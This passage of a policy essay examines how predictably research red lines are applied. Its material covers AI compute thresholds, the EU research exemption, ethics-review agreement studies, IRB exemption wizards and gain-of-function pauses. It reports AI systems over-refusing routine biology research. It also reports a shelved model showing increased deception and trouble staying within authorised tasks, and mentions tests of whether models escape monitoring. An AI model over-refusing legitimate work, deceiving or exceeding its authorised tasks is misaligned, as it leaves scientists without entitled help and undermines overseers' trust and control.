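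8 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 10²³

That is a hundredth of the European limit and a thousandth of the Californian one. The student can calculate this before renting anything, and two people working from the same plan should get nearly the same answer.

If the student starts from somebody else's model, the European Commission's guidelines apply a second threshold. A person who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the operations that went into the original. To pass that threshold with a model that took 10²⁵ operations, the student would need about 33 times as much computing as the eight processors provide in a year. California counts the original training and later modifications together, so it is less clear whether the combined total applies to somebody who makes a small change to another developer's very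 large model.

So the line is easy to find, but in December 2026 it became much harder to believe that it is in the right place. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These included some that set new records for ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic's remark that many models "used considerably less" and adds that the count includes training after the initial stage.

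Individually, most of these models therefore fall below California's limit. The law may still cover the company, since the statement refers only to "most" models, and another participant in the forum thread thought Anthropic could have used more compute on its largest models without contradicting it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a limit of 10²⁶ could miss capable models if used alone, and that relying on it had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, and McCandlish expects the lower limit to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

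Lowering the threshold tenfold would help only for a while. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's own illustration, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two, and the lower threshold would stop covering it soon after that. The disclosure also exposed a problem with enforcement. A developer can check the threshold in advance, but the public usually can't check whether the developer crossed it, because AI companies normally keep these figures secret for competitive reasons.

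Caputo had warned almost two years earlier (*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, 2025) that lawmakers were relying on the assumption that larger initial training runs are the path to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. Kaplan's figures support the warning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Anthropic had improved them by reinforcement learning.

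This matters because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed using pretraining loss as the basis for a new set of limits. Each laboratory would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining alone might lead developers to do more reinforcement learning instead, which has its own risks. OpenAI's models show this gap. GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result, but o3, a reasoning model, scored 149 on Anthropic's index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. The companies measure loss on different data and Anthropic ran the ability tests under varying conditions, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

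According to Radar Digital, Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can escape monitoring, and an estimate of how much of the development work AI is doing, and place independent evaluators inside the companies. This would probably track the danger more closely than any count of operations, but it would lose most of what made the count useful to an individual researcher before training. The exception is the share of the work that AI does, because a researcher usually decides that in the plan.

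### Europe's exemption for research

The EU AI Act mostly exempts researchers, through two provisions. The first covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Because it depends on purpose, this exemption can last for the life of the model. The second covers research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Even a company with entirely commercial plans can use it until the product is ready.

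This is close to a safe harbour for the student. An agent that runs thesis experiments on the department's cluster counts as scientific research, and the student can know this on the first day. That becomes less certain if the student later founds a company on the method or lets the public use the agent. A doctorate funded by an AI company might fail the "sole purpose" requirement from the beginning, because it might have more than one purpose. Even then, the exemption for work before release would protect most of the project.

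There are good reasons to exempt research this broadly. A university group could not handle the paperwork the Act requires of large developers, and a rule that deterred it from testing models would make AI less safe. Legislators also had no agreed list of dangerous experiments to put in the law. Exempting research let them keep false positives and chilling effects low without deciding which projects were harmful.

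The exemption covers much of the work that people who fear self-improving AI would most like to limit. The danger they describe could arise inside a laboratory months before anyone offers a product for sale. A developer that has to notify the Commission about a very large model may face questions during training, and a company that uses a model internally to provide a service to customers may count as having put it on the market. It is much less clear whether the Act would cover an agent that a company built only to do AI research and never let outsiders use. An engineer on that project could read the Act carefully and reasonably conclude that it did not apply.

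## Controlled comparisons: do people applying the same rule agree?

Few controlled studies have tested whether people agree when they apply the same rule to the same project. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 empirical studies of research ethics review but no controlled trial of a review procedure. A machine-learning conference ran a better test of agreement in 2021, although ethics wasn't its main subject.

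### One paper, two committees

In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS chose a tenth of the submitted papers at random and sent each one to two committees. Each committee had its own reviewers and area chair, who recommends whether to accept the paper. The committees did not know about the experiment, according to *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues. The results cover 882 papers.

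The organisers mainly wanted to know how consistently committees accept papers, but reviewers could also flag a paper for ethics review. Bengio, Raji and colleagues report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that one set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22. Only three papers were flagged by both.

| | Second committee flagged it | Second committee did not | Total |
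|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged it | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

The committees agreed on 843 papers (3 + 840), or 95.6%, which sounds excellent. But flags were so rare that committees ticking the box at random would also have agreed nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance people achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In numbers of papers, the calculation goes like this:

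1. With random flags, both committees would flag 23 × 22 ÷ 882 ≈ 0.57 papers.
2. Neither would flag 859 × 860 ÷ 882 ≈ 837.57 papers.
3. Chance alone would therefore produce agreement on about 838.1 papers.
4. The committees agreed on 843 − 838.1 = 4.9 papers more than that.
5. With perfect agreement, they would have agreed on 882 − 838.1 = 43.9 more.
6. Kappa is 4.9 ÷ 43.9 ≈ 0.11.

The two committees agreed more often than chance would predict. If reviewers had ticked the box at random, there would have been only about a 2% chance of both committees flagging three or more of the same papers. A paper that one committee flagged had a 13% chance of a flag from the other, compared with about 2% for the remaining papers. The estimate of agreement is imprecise, since one more shared paper would have raised kappa to about 0.16. But authors whose paper was flagged could still expect that a different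 committee would not have flagged it.

The same committees agreed much better about which papers to accept. They reached different decisions on 203 of the 882 papers, or 23%, compared with about 35% expected from random decisions. That gives a kappa of about 0.35, three times the figure for ethics flags. Part of the difference may be procedural, because a committee discusses whether to accept a paper, while a single reviewer could send it for ethics review. Reviewers flagged 265 of the conference's 9,122 submissions, and only eight of those had flags from more than one reviewer.

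Specialists then examined the flagged papers, and they agreed more often. The organisers had recruited 105 ethics reviewers from many disciplines, and 202 papers received reports from two of them. Based on percentages from Bengio and colleagues, both specialists saw an ethical issue in about 39% of these papers, neither did in about 35%, and they split on the other 26%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.5. This is only loosely comparable with 0.11 because the specialists saw only papers already flagged, but it suggests that the weakest step was choosing which papers to send them. The specialists also disagreed on about 35% of papers over whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue.

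The organisers counted flagged papers with no real ethical issue as false positives. Some reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were poorly presented. Others had reported plagiarism, which the organisers had mistakenly given as an example on the form even though it belonged to a different procedure. Late in the process, the organisers found false negatives by searching the submissions for keywords. The search turned up papers that used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and papers on surveillance or on generating faces and voices.

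A program can search papers for the name of a withdrawn dataset, which a reviewer who has never heard of the dataset would miss. Bengio and colleagues recommended running such searches routinely and giving reviewers better guidance and training. A keyword search for "self-improving" would also find plenty of papers, but someone would still have to decide which were dangerous.

These results are five years old, and NeurIPS had only begun ethics review the year before, so reviewers may have improved since. No conference seems to have published a repeat of the test. At least one of the problems may persist elsewhere, because ICML's 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), still lists plagiarism as an example of an issue for ethics review.

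### Several ethics committees, one study

Medical ethics committees have more experience than conference reviewers, and they discuss each study at length. The Health Research Authority, which oversees 67 of these committees in England, sometimes sends the same real application to 15 or 20 of them and compares the minutes of their meetings, an exercise it calls Shared Ethical Debate. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analyses two of these exercises and a third case, in which a research team submitted the same trial to 12 committees without telling them that it was also studying their decisions.

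| Study under review | Committees | Verdicts | Chance that two committees differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 51% |
| "Safer sleep boxes" for babies who sleep beside a parent | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 39% |
| Two blood transfusion practices for premature babies | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 41% |

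A provisional opinion means the committee wants changes or more information before it approves the study. The last column is calculated from the verdicts and gives the chance that two committees chosen at random reached different verdicts. For the herbal medicine study, someone who knew one committee's verdict could have predicted another's about as well as by tossing a coin.

Ordinary applications probably produce less disagreement than this. Herbal medicine is a contentious subject, and in the first two exercises the committees couldn't question the researchers, as they could in the transfusion trial. Ten committees in that trial asked for a written response, and eight of them then approved it. All three committees that rejected the trial objected to the plan to enrol babies unless their parents opted out, and two of them thought opt-out consent was wrong for any randomised trial. The authority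 could have settled that dispute in advance with a sentence on whether such trials may use it.

The committees' concerns varied even more than their verdicts. In the herbal medicine exercise they raised 130 themes, only eight of which came up in more than half the committees. Trace and Kolstoe scored each committee by the share of its themes that about half or more of the committees raised. The average scores in the three exercises were 0.23, 0.35 and 0.32, and only one of the 47 reviews scored above 0.5. Many of the themes were small requests about wording, so the scores exaggerate how much the committees differed on serious matters. But the minutes contained no clear reason why similar discussions led to different verdicts, which makes it hard for a researcher to learn from an earlier decision.

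A less contentious study was approved more easily. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a project in which nurses at 14 American hospitals noted everyday breakdowns in how their wards worked. The coordinators sent every hospital a template based on an application that a university IRB in San Antonio had already approved. One hospital accepted that approval. The boards at the other 13 reviewed the project themselves and all approved it, 11 through the expedited procedure and two at a full meeting.

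Even here the boards did not follow the precedent completely. The San Antonio board had accepted verbal consent from the nurses, but 12 of the 13 boards wanted it in writing. A researcher who relied on the first board's decision would have correctly expected approval but not the need for written consent. That is a minor mistake, and most researchers could accept a rule that left only such details uncertain.

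Boards that agree may all have missed the same danger. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study in which Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels at large American medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases, but half the reviews did not compare the proposed research's risks with its benefits. Boards with these habits could agree about consent forms and still approve a study that was too dangerous. A test of a research red line therefore needs to count matching verdicts and also include some projects whose danger the organisers have established independently.

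### Official charts as an answer key

Researchers can also compare a board's decision with the answer in the regulator's guidance. They can use OHRP's decision charts to determine what level of review a study needs. In *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020) applied the charts to 313 studies that boards at US veterans' hospitals had approved.

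The charts supported the boards' choice of procedure for 97.8% of the 140 studies that went to a full board and 93.8% of the 113 that had expedited review, but for only 75% of the 60 exempt studies. Ten of the exempt studies should have had a review, six by the expedited procedure and four by the full board.

Deciding whether a study is exempt most resembles the problem a researcher faces with a red line, because it determines whether anybody will examine the project at all. A board that sends a harmless survey to a full meeting wastes an afternoon, but members may notice the mistake, whereas a wrongly exempted study may never get another look. Hall and colleagues concluded that exempt studies need more scrutiny. Their sample contained only studies that had reached a board, so it left out any whose researchers wrongly decided they didn't need to ask anyone. The true number of missed studies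 could therefore be higher.

Some of the difficulty comes from the definition of a human subject. *Journalists, district attorneys and researchers* describes how IRBs gave widely different levels of review to two studies of healthcare institutions. When a researcher asks hospital managers about their hospital, one board may think the subject is the hospital and another may think it is the managers.

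### The exemption wizard

In 2014, the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US agencies and research institutions, began testing how well researchers working alone could determine whether their studies were exempt. It built a "wizard", an online form that turned OHRP's charts into a series of questions and told the researcher whether the study was exempt. Researchers at 10 universities entered 542 studies, and each university's IRB judged the same studies independently. The form took less than 15 minutes on average, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*.

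The wizard fully processed only 264 of the 542 studies. Its answer matched the IRB's for 81% of these, or about 214, which is only about 40% of all the studies. It flagged roughly 30% of the 542 for possible closer review, for instance because the participants were children or the researcher's own students. It flagged another 120, more than one in five, because the answers suggested that the researcher was confused about what counts as "research" or a "human subject", the two definitions that decide whether the Common Rule applies.

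The project's team reviewed the roughly 50 disagreements and thought the true agreement might be as high as 94%. In at least 10 cases, the university had applied stricter criteria than the federal rule. In up to 23 others, the researcher had misunderstood one of the exempt categories. Excluding the first group is fair when judging whether the wizard follows the federal rule, and it raises agreement to about 85%. Excluding the second group is harder to justify, because the pilot was meant to test whether researchers could apply the categories correctly, so 85% is a better estimate than 94% of how knowable the rule is in advance.

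Researchers in the pilot also had little reason to cheat. According to *IRB Wizard*, Temple University's instructions for participants, the wizard gave an unofficial determination and a code to paste into the ordinary application. The IRB made the real decision, so nobody could start sooner by describing a sensitive question as harmless. The pilot therefore couldn't measure the effect of the conflict of interest HHS worries about.

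After the pilot, the designers moved the questions that could rule a study out to the beginning of the form. In a live demonstration, the form rejected an ineligible study in under four minutes. They also limited the form to a few common kinds of work, such as surveys, interviews, classroom research and the reuse of existing data. The first version had not screened properly for sensitive information, so they added questions on matters such as drug use, crime and immigration status, and referred studies to the IRB if they collected these details along with people's identities. They clarified confusing definitions by contrasting terms, such as observing people and interacting with them, and listed activities that do not count as research.

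Most of these changes made the wizard answer fewer questions. This was sensible because a tool that reliably clears half the harmless studies is more useful than one that classifies everything but is often wrong. The same approach could work for a red line. A form could pick out projects that are clearly outside the rule and send the rest to a person, so researchers wouldn't have to decide whether a project is dangerous.

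*Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* recounts that HHS proposed an official decision tool in 2015, but researchers said they couldn't support one without a chance to review and validate it. The final rule did not require a tool, and some universities have built their own. Iowa State University's *IRB Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) is a cautious example. Researchers there can't use the wizard if they have outside funding, a conflict of interest or vulnerable participants, and the head of department has to sign the form. They must also describe the study in their own words, and the university revokes the exemption if the description contradicts their answers. Even after extensive user testing, the university expects some people to misread the questions. It hopes to drop the written description once the wizard has proved accurate.

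The University of Wisconsin-Madison built a tool for the earlier question of whether a project counts as research. Submissions to its IRB then fell dramatically, according to *Self-certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* (2017). The drop doesn't show that the people who stopped submitting had classified their projects correctly, which would take a comparison like the one in the pilot.

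All of this concerns surveys and other minimal-risk studies, and IRBs have seen thousands like them. A wizard for self-improving AI could ask about the planned method, such as whether a person will approve each change to an agent's weights. But if it also asked whether the work could greatly accelerate AI research, its designers would have no regulator's chart to check the answer against. If a fifth of researchers are confused about "human subject" after decades of guidance, a higher share would probably be confused about "recursive self-improvement".

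### Dual-use research and language models

Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) pointed out in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* that American institutions had applied the rules on dual-use research of concern for more than a decade with little evidence on whether reviewers agree. They collected detailed reviews of real projects, using a modified version of the risk assessment framework in the government's guide. An agency could do something similar with the July 2026 definitions before it publishes guidance. It could give 20 proposals, including the tuberculosis experiment, to 10 institutional committees and use their disagreements to identify which phrases need an example.

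Biologists also have an online tool, presented in *Dual-Use Quickscan*, for assessing whether their work has dual-use potential. To find out how far they can rely on it, researchers could repeat the wizard pilot with this tool and compare its results with committees' independent decisions.

Language models could classify projects much faster than committees, but tests on biology have gone badly. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave 107 tasks to 10 models in 16 set-ups. Sixty-one were routine tasks adapted from published research, and 46 were invented tasks that concealed a hazard in the attached data. One routine task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. One hazardous task was to help produce an unnamed protein, which the model could identify as a toxin only by inspecting the sequence file.

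The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often. Systems that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones (the correlation was 0.91), so the stricter systems were mostly no better at identifying real hazards. Most refusals came from the companies' automatic filters, which seemed to react to words like "pathogen" before the model had examined the data.

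Wintermute and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out, which is closer to what a review committee does. GPT-5.5 and Grok then caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. But in one set-up GPT-5.5 and its filter together refused 60% of the routine tasks. The test used models from the first half of 2026. Newer ones may be better at spotting a concealed toxin, but greater ability wouldn't determine how cautious they should be. Wintermute and colleagues set no correct refusal rate, because they think the acceptable level of risk depends on human values and on who is using the system.

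Models agree when they have an answer key. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three language models used a list of errors that the researchers had planted in scientific papers to check whether reviews had caught them. Kappa between each pair of models was about 0.9. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), people and models applied a standard reporting checklist to medical studies. Overall agreement was 85%, with complete agreement on basic formatting items and less on complicated questions of method.

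Models can also apply one set of categories to far more work than any committee could read. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used keyword filters and a language model to screen about 52,000 biology preprints, scoring them on criteria that included nine categories of dual-use concern. Using one system avoids the differences between committees that Trace and Kolstoe found. But the system can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, so somebody would need to check a sample by hand, including papers it cleared.

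A researcher could reasonably use a language model on the first day to check the factual parts of a rule, such as whether a microbe is on a list or a plan includes human approval. If applying the rule requires judging "substantial risk", the answer may depend more on which company's model the researcher asks than on the project.

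## Administrative records: what was stopped, cleared and missed

The US government has twice stopped pathogen research it was already funding, in 2014 and in 2025. Between those dates it ran a review system that received very few proposals. These records are useful because they concern real projects whose scientists stood to lose funding. Conferences and AI companies have much shorter records, mostly about finished papers and models.

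### Twenty-one projects in 2014

In October 2014, the U.S. government stopped releasing new money for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIH initially identified 18 projects that the pause might cover, according to HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014). Work under contract stopped, and scientists with grants had to decide whether to pause voluntarily. NIH wrote to the lead scientists, asked whether they thought the pause covered their projects, and went through the experimental details with them.

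This was a fairly good way to apply a vague rule. Officials explained that the pause did not cover computer modelling or work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus. A scientist who was still unsure could ask the funding agency. But the agency decided unclear cases one at a time, so the scientist might not know whether the pause applied until an official replied.

The total eventually reached 21 projects, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). NIH exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, McNeil (2017) reported in the New York Times article *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*. The early exemptions included studies to develop animal models of MERS, according to Senate testimony by a former head of NIH's science policy office (Wolinetz (2024), *Oversight of U.S.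 Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*). Two influenza projects waited until 2018, when a new review approved them. Discover reported that some other influenza and MERS work was still on hold when the pause ended.

It is harder to trace what happened to the remaining projects, about nine in all. Some of the grants may have run out, because officials had planned for a 12-month pause and it lasted more than three years.

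The 10 exceptions, which covered nearly half the stops, are poor evidence that those projects were harmless and had been stopped by mistake. The head of an agency could grant an exception only for research that was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security", and an animal model of MERS could be both urgent and risky.

Critics think NIH also cleared work that it should have stopped. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, draws on emails the group obtained through a lawsuit. One committee member reasoned that if the work involved "just one gene", it should be acceptable. If the critics are right, this was a false negative that the public learned about only because the group sued.

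### Four referrals under the 2017 framework

Under the framework that replaced the pause, agencies had to refer a proposal to the health department if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. By September 2022, the department had reviewed three proposals, all involving influenza and all from one NIH institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID).

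By July 2025 the department had examined four projects, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Scientists modified three of them or removed parts to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that used agents on the dual-use list. These figures don't give a meaningful referral rate, because the framework wasn't limited to that list and most work with a listed agent doesn't enhance it. Still, the department examined about one proposal every two years in a field with hundreds of projects.

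Either very few projects met the definition or agencies failed to refer some that did. In its 2023 report, GAO could not rule out the second explanation because the health department had never set a standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that the phrase could mean a dangerous pathogen was more likely than not to result, while others might take it to mean that one was certain to result. The published examples the framework cited mostly repeated the definition.

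NIH officials told GAO that the criteria were well defined, but NIAID had written its own guidance on applying them, which advised staff to refer a project if in doubt. Officials at the health department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention acknowledged that more clarity would help. GAO recommended a written standard in January 2023, and nearly three years later the department hadn't produced one.

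The count of four also leaves out projects that scientists changed before any referral. When a NIAID committee decided that a proposal needed the department's review, the applicants could go ahead with the review, modify or remove the worrying work, or submit a new proposal. The public total doesn't show how many applicants changed or dropped work at this point.

Wolinetz says officials never designed the dual-use policies to stop experiments. In her view, the policies' main achievement was to make scientists and institutions pause to consider the risks and how to reduce them. Counting prohibited projects would not measure that benefit. She also recalls that after years of discussion, experts still could not agree on a definition that covered the dangerous studies without including too many low-risk ones, and that the list of 15 agents was a compromise.

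Better records probably exist inside the government. Health agencies send White House officials an unpublished report on their dual-use projects and the steps taken to reduce the risks. GAO recommended in 2026 that the department publish the total number of projects and the outcomes of its risk reviews. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, but it promised to be open about the scope of the research in future. Some officials told the auditors they would support publishing the number of proposals that agencies turned down because of risk. This would be an easy improvement, and the figures could also include proposals that applicants changed or withdrew.

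### The 2025 suspensions

Two days after President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025, NIH refused new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and told scientists to start checking their existing work (*Implementation Update*, 2025). On 18 June it announced the suspensions in a second notice, also called *Implementation Update* (2025). Scientists had 12 days, until 30 June, to report any covered work that NIH had missed, using a definition that specialists found ambiguous.

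| | 2014 pause | 2025 suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any infectious agent or toxin that met the definition |
| Projects stopped | 21 | More than 40 |
| Exceptions | Possible for urgent work; NIH made 10 | None |
| Scientist's part | Discuss with NIH whether the pause applied | Search existing work and report anything covered |
| Planned length | 12 months | Until a new policy, due in 120 days |
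| Actual length | More than three years | More than a year |

By late July, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), a research and activist organisation that campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. In a letter, Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. It isn't clear how many of these NIH later suspended.

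NIH had flagged 12 of the tuberculosis awards under the outcome covering resistance to useful drugs. By Treatment Action Group's account, most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacteria resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. Others were meant to weaken the bacteria. All had passed peer review and complied with the existing rules on biological hazards. The American Society for Microbiology, in a letter on behalf of 40 organisations, also objected to the suspensions and warned that they would hamper the development of treatments and diagnostics (ASM (2025)).

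The dispute is mainly about how the list was made. Treatment Action Group cites a Washington Post report that Memoli overrode NIH's experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the experts had judged safe. The group believes this shows that the suspensions were arbitrary and that officials had misunderstood decades of research.

NIH replied in a post on X, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The agency said the director's office had asked NIAID staff for every project that could fall under the definition. The staff identified these projects but then "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones were actually dangerous, and shortened the list. Memoli told them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, and officials would make a final decision on each project under the new policy.

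In both accounts, NIH's experts took some projects off the list and Memoli put them back. If he wanted a list of every possible case, the experts had answered a different question from the one he asked. Pausing doubtful projects for a few weeks for review is also a reasonable precaution if the danger is great enough.

But in its June notice, NIH had told scientists it would suspend projects "meeting the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research", and did not mention projects that might meet it. A tuberculosis researcher who read the notice carefully and concluded that their project was outside the definition could still have lost funding, even if NIH's own experts agreed, because officials were using a broader test than the published one. Better wording of the definition wouldn't have helped, since officials suspended projects without deciding whether they met it.

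The share of suspensions that were mistaken depends on whose judgement one accepts. If the experts were right about nearly a dozen studies, roughly a quarter of the suspensions were false positives, and the rest might include more. By NIH's account, there were no false positives yet because nobody had made a final decision about any project. Treatment Action Group wants more tuberculosis research, so it has an obvious reason to side with the experts, but NIH's statement confirms that staff had excluded some projects.

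The temporary pause was still in place for the flagged projects when the new policy appeared in July 2026. According to NIH, the suspension will end once agencies have published their guidance and set up the national review body. Even then, funding will not resume automatically, because officials will first put each flagged project through the new policy's procedure. It isn't clear whether NIH has lifted the suspension.

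Suspensions made without a finding of danger have therefore held up scientists' work for at least a year. That is long enough for a laboratory to lose its trained staff and for a doctoral student to need another project. A pause that long is much closer to cancelling a project than to the two-day discussion in the earlier calculation about false alarms.

### How often conference reviewers raise a flag

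Reviewers flagged about 3% of NeurIPS submissions for ethics review in 2021. NeurIPS (2023) published comparable figures for the next two years.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | 362 of 10,411 (3.5%) | 395 of 12,345 (3.2%) |
| Datasets and benchmarks | 112 of 447 (25.1%) | 107 of 976 (11.0%) |
| Total | 474 of 10,858 (4.4%) | 502 of 13,321 (3.8%) |

The organisers thought the lower rate in 2023 meant that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That may be right, especially for datasets, where the number of flags barely changed although submissions more than doubled. But reviewers could also have become less alert, and the flags alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

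The review form can affect the numbers too. In 2022, reviewers could flag a main-track paper without giving a category of concern, and many did. In 2023, they had to choose at least one. Flags for discrimination and bias then rose from 47 to 122, and flags for inappropriate applications and impact rose from 47 to 76, probably in part because of the new requirement. Inappropriate applications and impact is the category most likely to include a red line on dangerous AI, and reviewers used it for only about 0.6% of main-track papers.

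*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) also gives some evidence of how many flags were mistaken that year. Of 419 flagged papers in the main track, 115 had no category. The organisers read those 115 and found no apparent ethical issue in 103, so by their own judgement at least 25% of main-track flags (103 of 419) were false positives. In the datasets track the share was 62% (50 of 81). These totals differ somewhat from those published a year later, so the percentages are approximate.

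Of the other 31 datasets papers, two had confirmed issues that were minor, 25 had serious ones, and four had issues severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. These flags were right far more often than those in the hypothetical example where more than 98% were wrong. But that example concerned rare, catastrophic dangers, while the organisers were also looking for missing consent, privacy problems and unsuitable licences, which are much more common. A reviewer who is good at spotting these may be no better than others at spotting a dangerous experiment.

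The organisers also repeated the previous year's keyword search for missed papers. Such a search can't count all the missed papers, because a paper with a new kind of problem might not contain any of the keywords.

### Decisions by AI companies

In May 2025, Anthropic handled a doubtful case much as NIH does, but with a milder consequence. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore released the model with the stricter safeguards as a precaution, including tighter security for the model's weights and filters against requests related to such weapons (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

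If Anthropic was wrong about the danger, it had spent money on unnecessary safeguards, but customers still got the model. The rule "treat it as dangerous if you can't rule it out" is therefore much easier to defend than it would be if each doubtful case led to a suspension. Scientists do bear some of the burden, because the filters block some of their harmless questions.

Published estimates of that burden vary widely depending on whose requests are counted. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated that a set of such filters would increase refusals in the company's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. But in the biology test by Wintermute and colleagues, AI systems refused between 7% and 74% of routine research tasks. Both can be true, because most customers never ask about pathogens. If biologists send one request in 1,000, and filters block half of theirs and nobody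 else's, the overall rate is only 0.05%, which looks negligible to the company but is very frustrating for the biologists. To learn how often its filters wrongly block scientific work, a company therefore has to measure scientists' requests separately.

OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

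This decision rested on the behaviour of a finished model, which is better evidence than a forecast about an experiment nobody has run. The company can also keep testing a shelved model to find out whether its worries were justified. But the decision came only after the engineers had done the work. They might learn from it what to avoid next time, if the company explained which training choices caused the deception.

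### Why nobody can calculate the error rate

A false positive rate is the number of harmless projects that officials stopped divided by the number of harmless projects overall. The records contain neither number. Officials know how many projects they stopped, but not how many of those were harmless, because no one can observe what a stopped project would have done.

Take the 21 projects in the 2014 pause, and let *d* be the number that would have caused serious harm. The share of stops that were mistaken is

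(21 − *d*) ÷ 21

A stop was a mistake if the work was not dangerous. The count of 21 stops doesn't show how many were mistakes, and neither do the 10 exceptions, because officials granted them for urgency.

In its 2026 review of the literature, GAO found no source that identified an accident, illness or outbreak as the definite result of gain-of-function research of concern. Seven of the eight experts it interviewed couldn't identify one either. The eighth thought that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", while another considered a laboratory accident possible but also thought other explanations plausible. Experts therefore disagree about whether research that went ahead caused the pandemic, which would be the most important false negative.

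A clean record would also be weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose each of 300 projects had a one in 1,000 chance of starting an outbreak. The chance that all 300 would finish without one is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

The chance of seeing no outbreak would be about 74%, even though each project carried a risk that many people would find unacceptable for a potential pandemic. Someone reviewing the record might conclude that all 300 projects had been safe. Misuse of published results is even harder to count, because it could happen decades later and the culprit might not mention where the idea came from.

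A "false positive" can mean that a stopped project would have turned out fine, or that its risk at the time was too low to justify stopping it. Only the second is a fair test of a reviewer, since even a project with a 10% chance of disaster would usually turn out fine. But applying that test requires an estimate of the risk, and the experts who would have to make it are often the people who disagreed about the project.

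Officials could still learn a good deal about avoidable mistakes by giving a new panel a sample of stopped and cleared projects without revealing the original decisions. They could then publish how often the panel disagreed and why. The disagreements would at least show which phrases in the rule need work, although agreement wouldn't prove that either group had judged the danger correctly. The panel could begin with the tuberculosis studies that NIH's experts took off the list.

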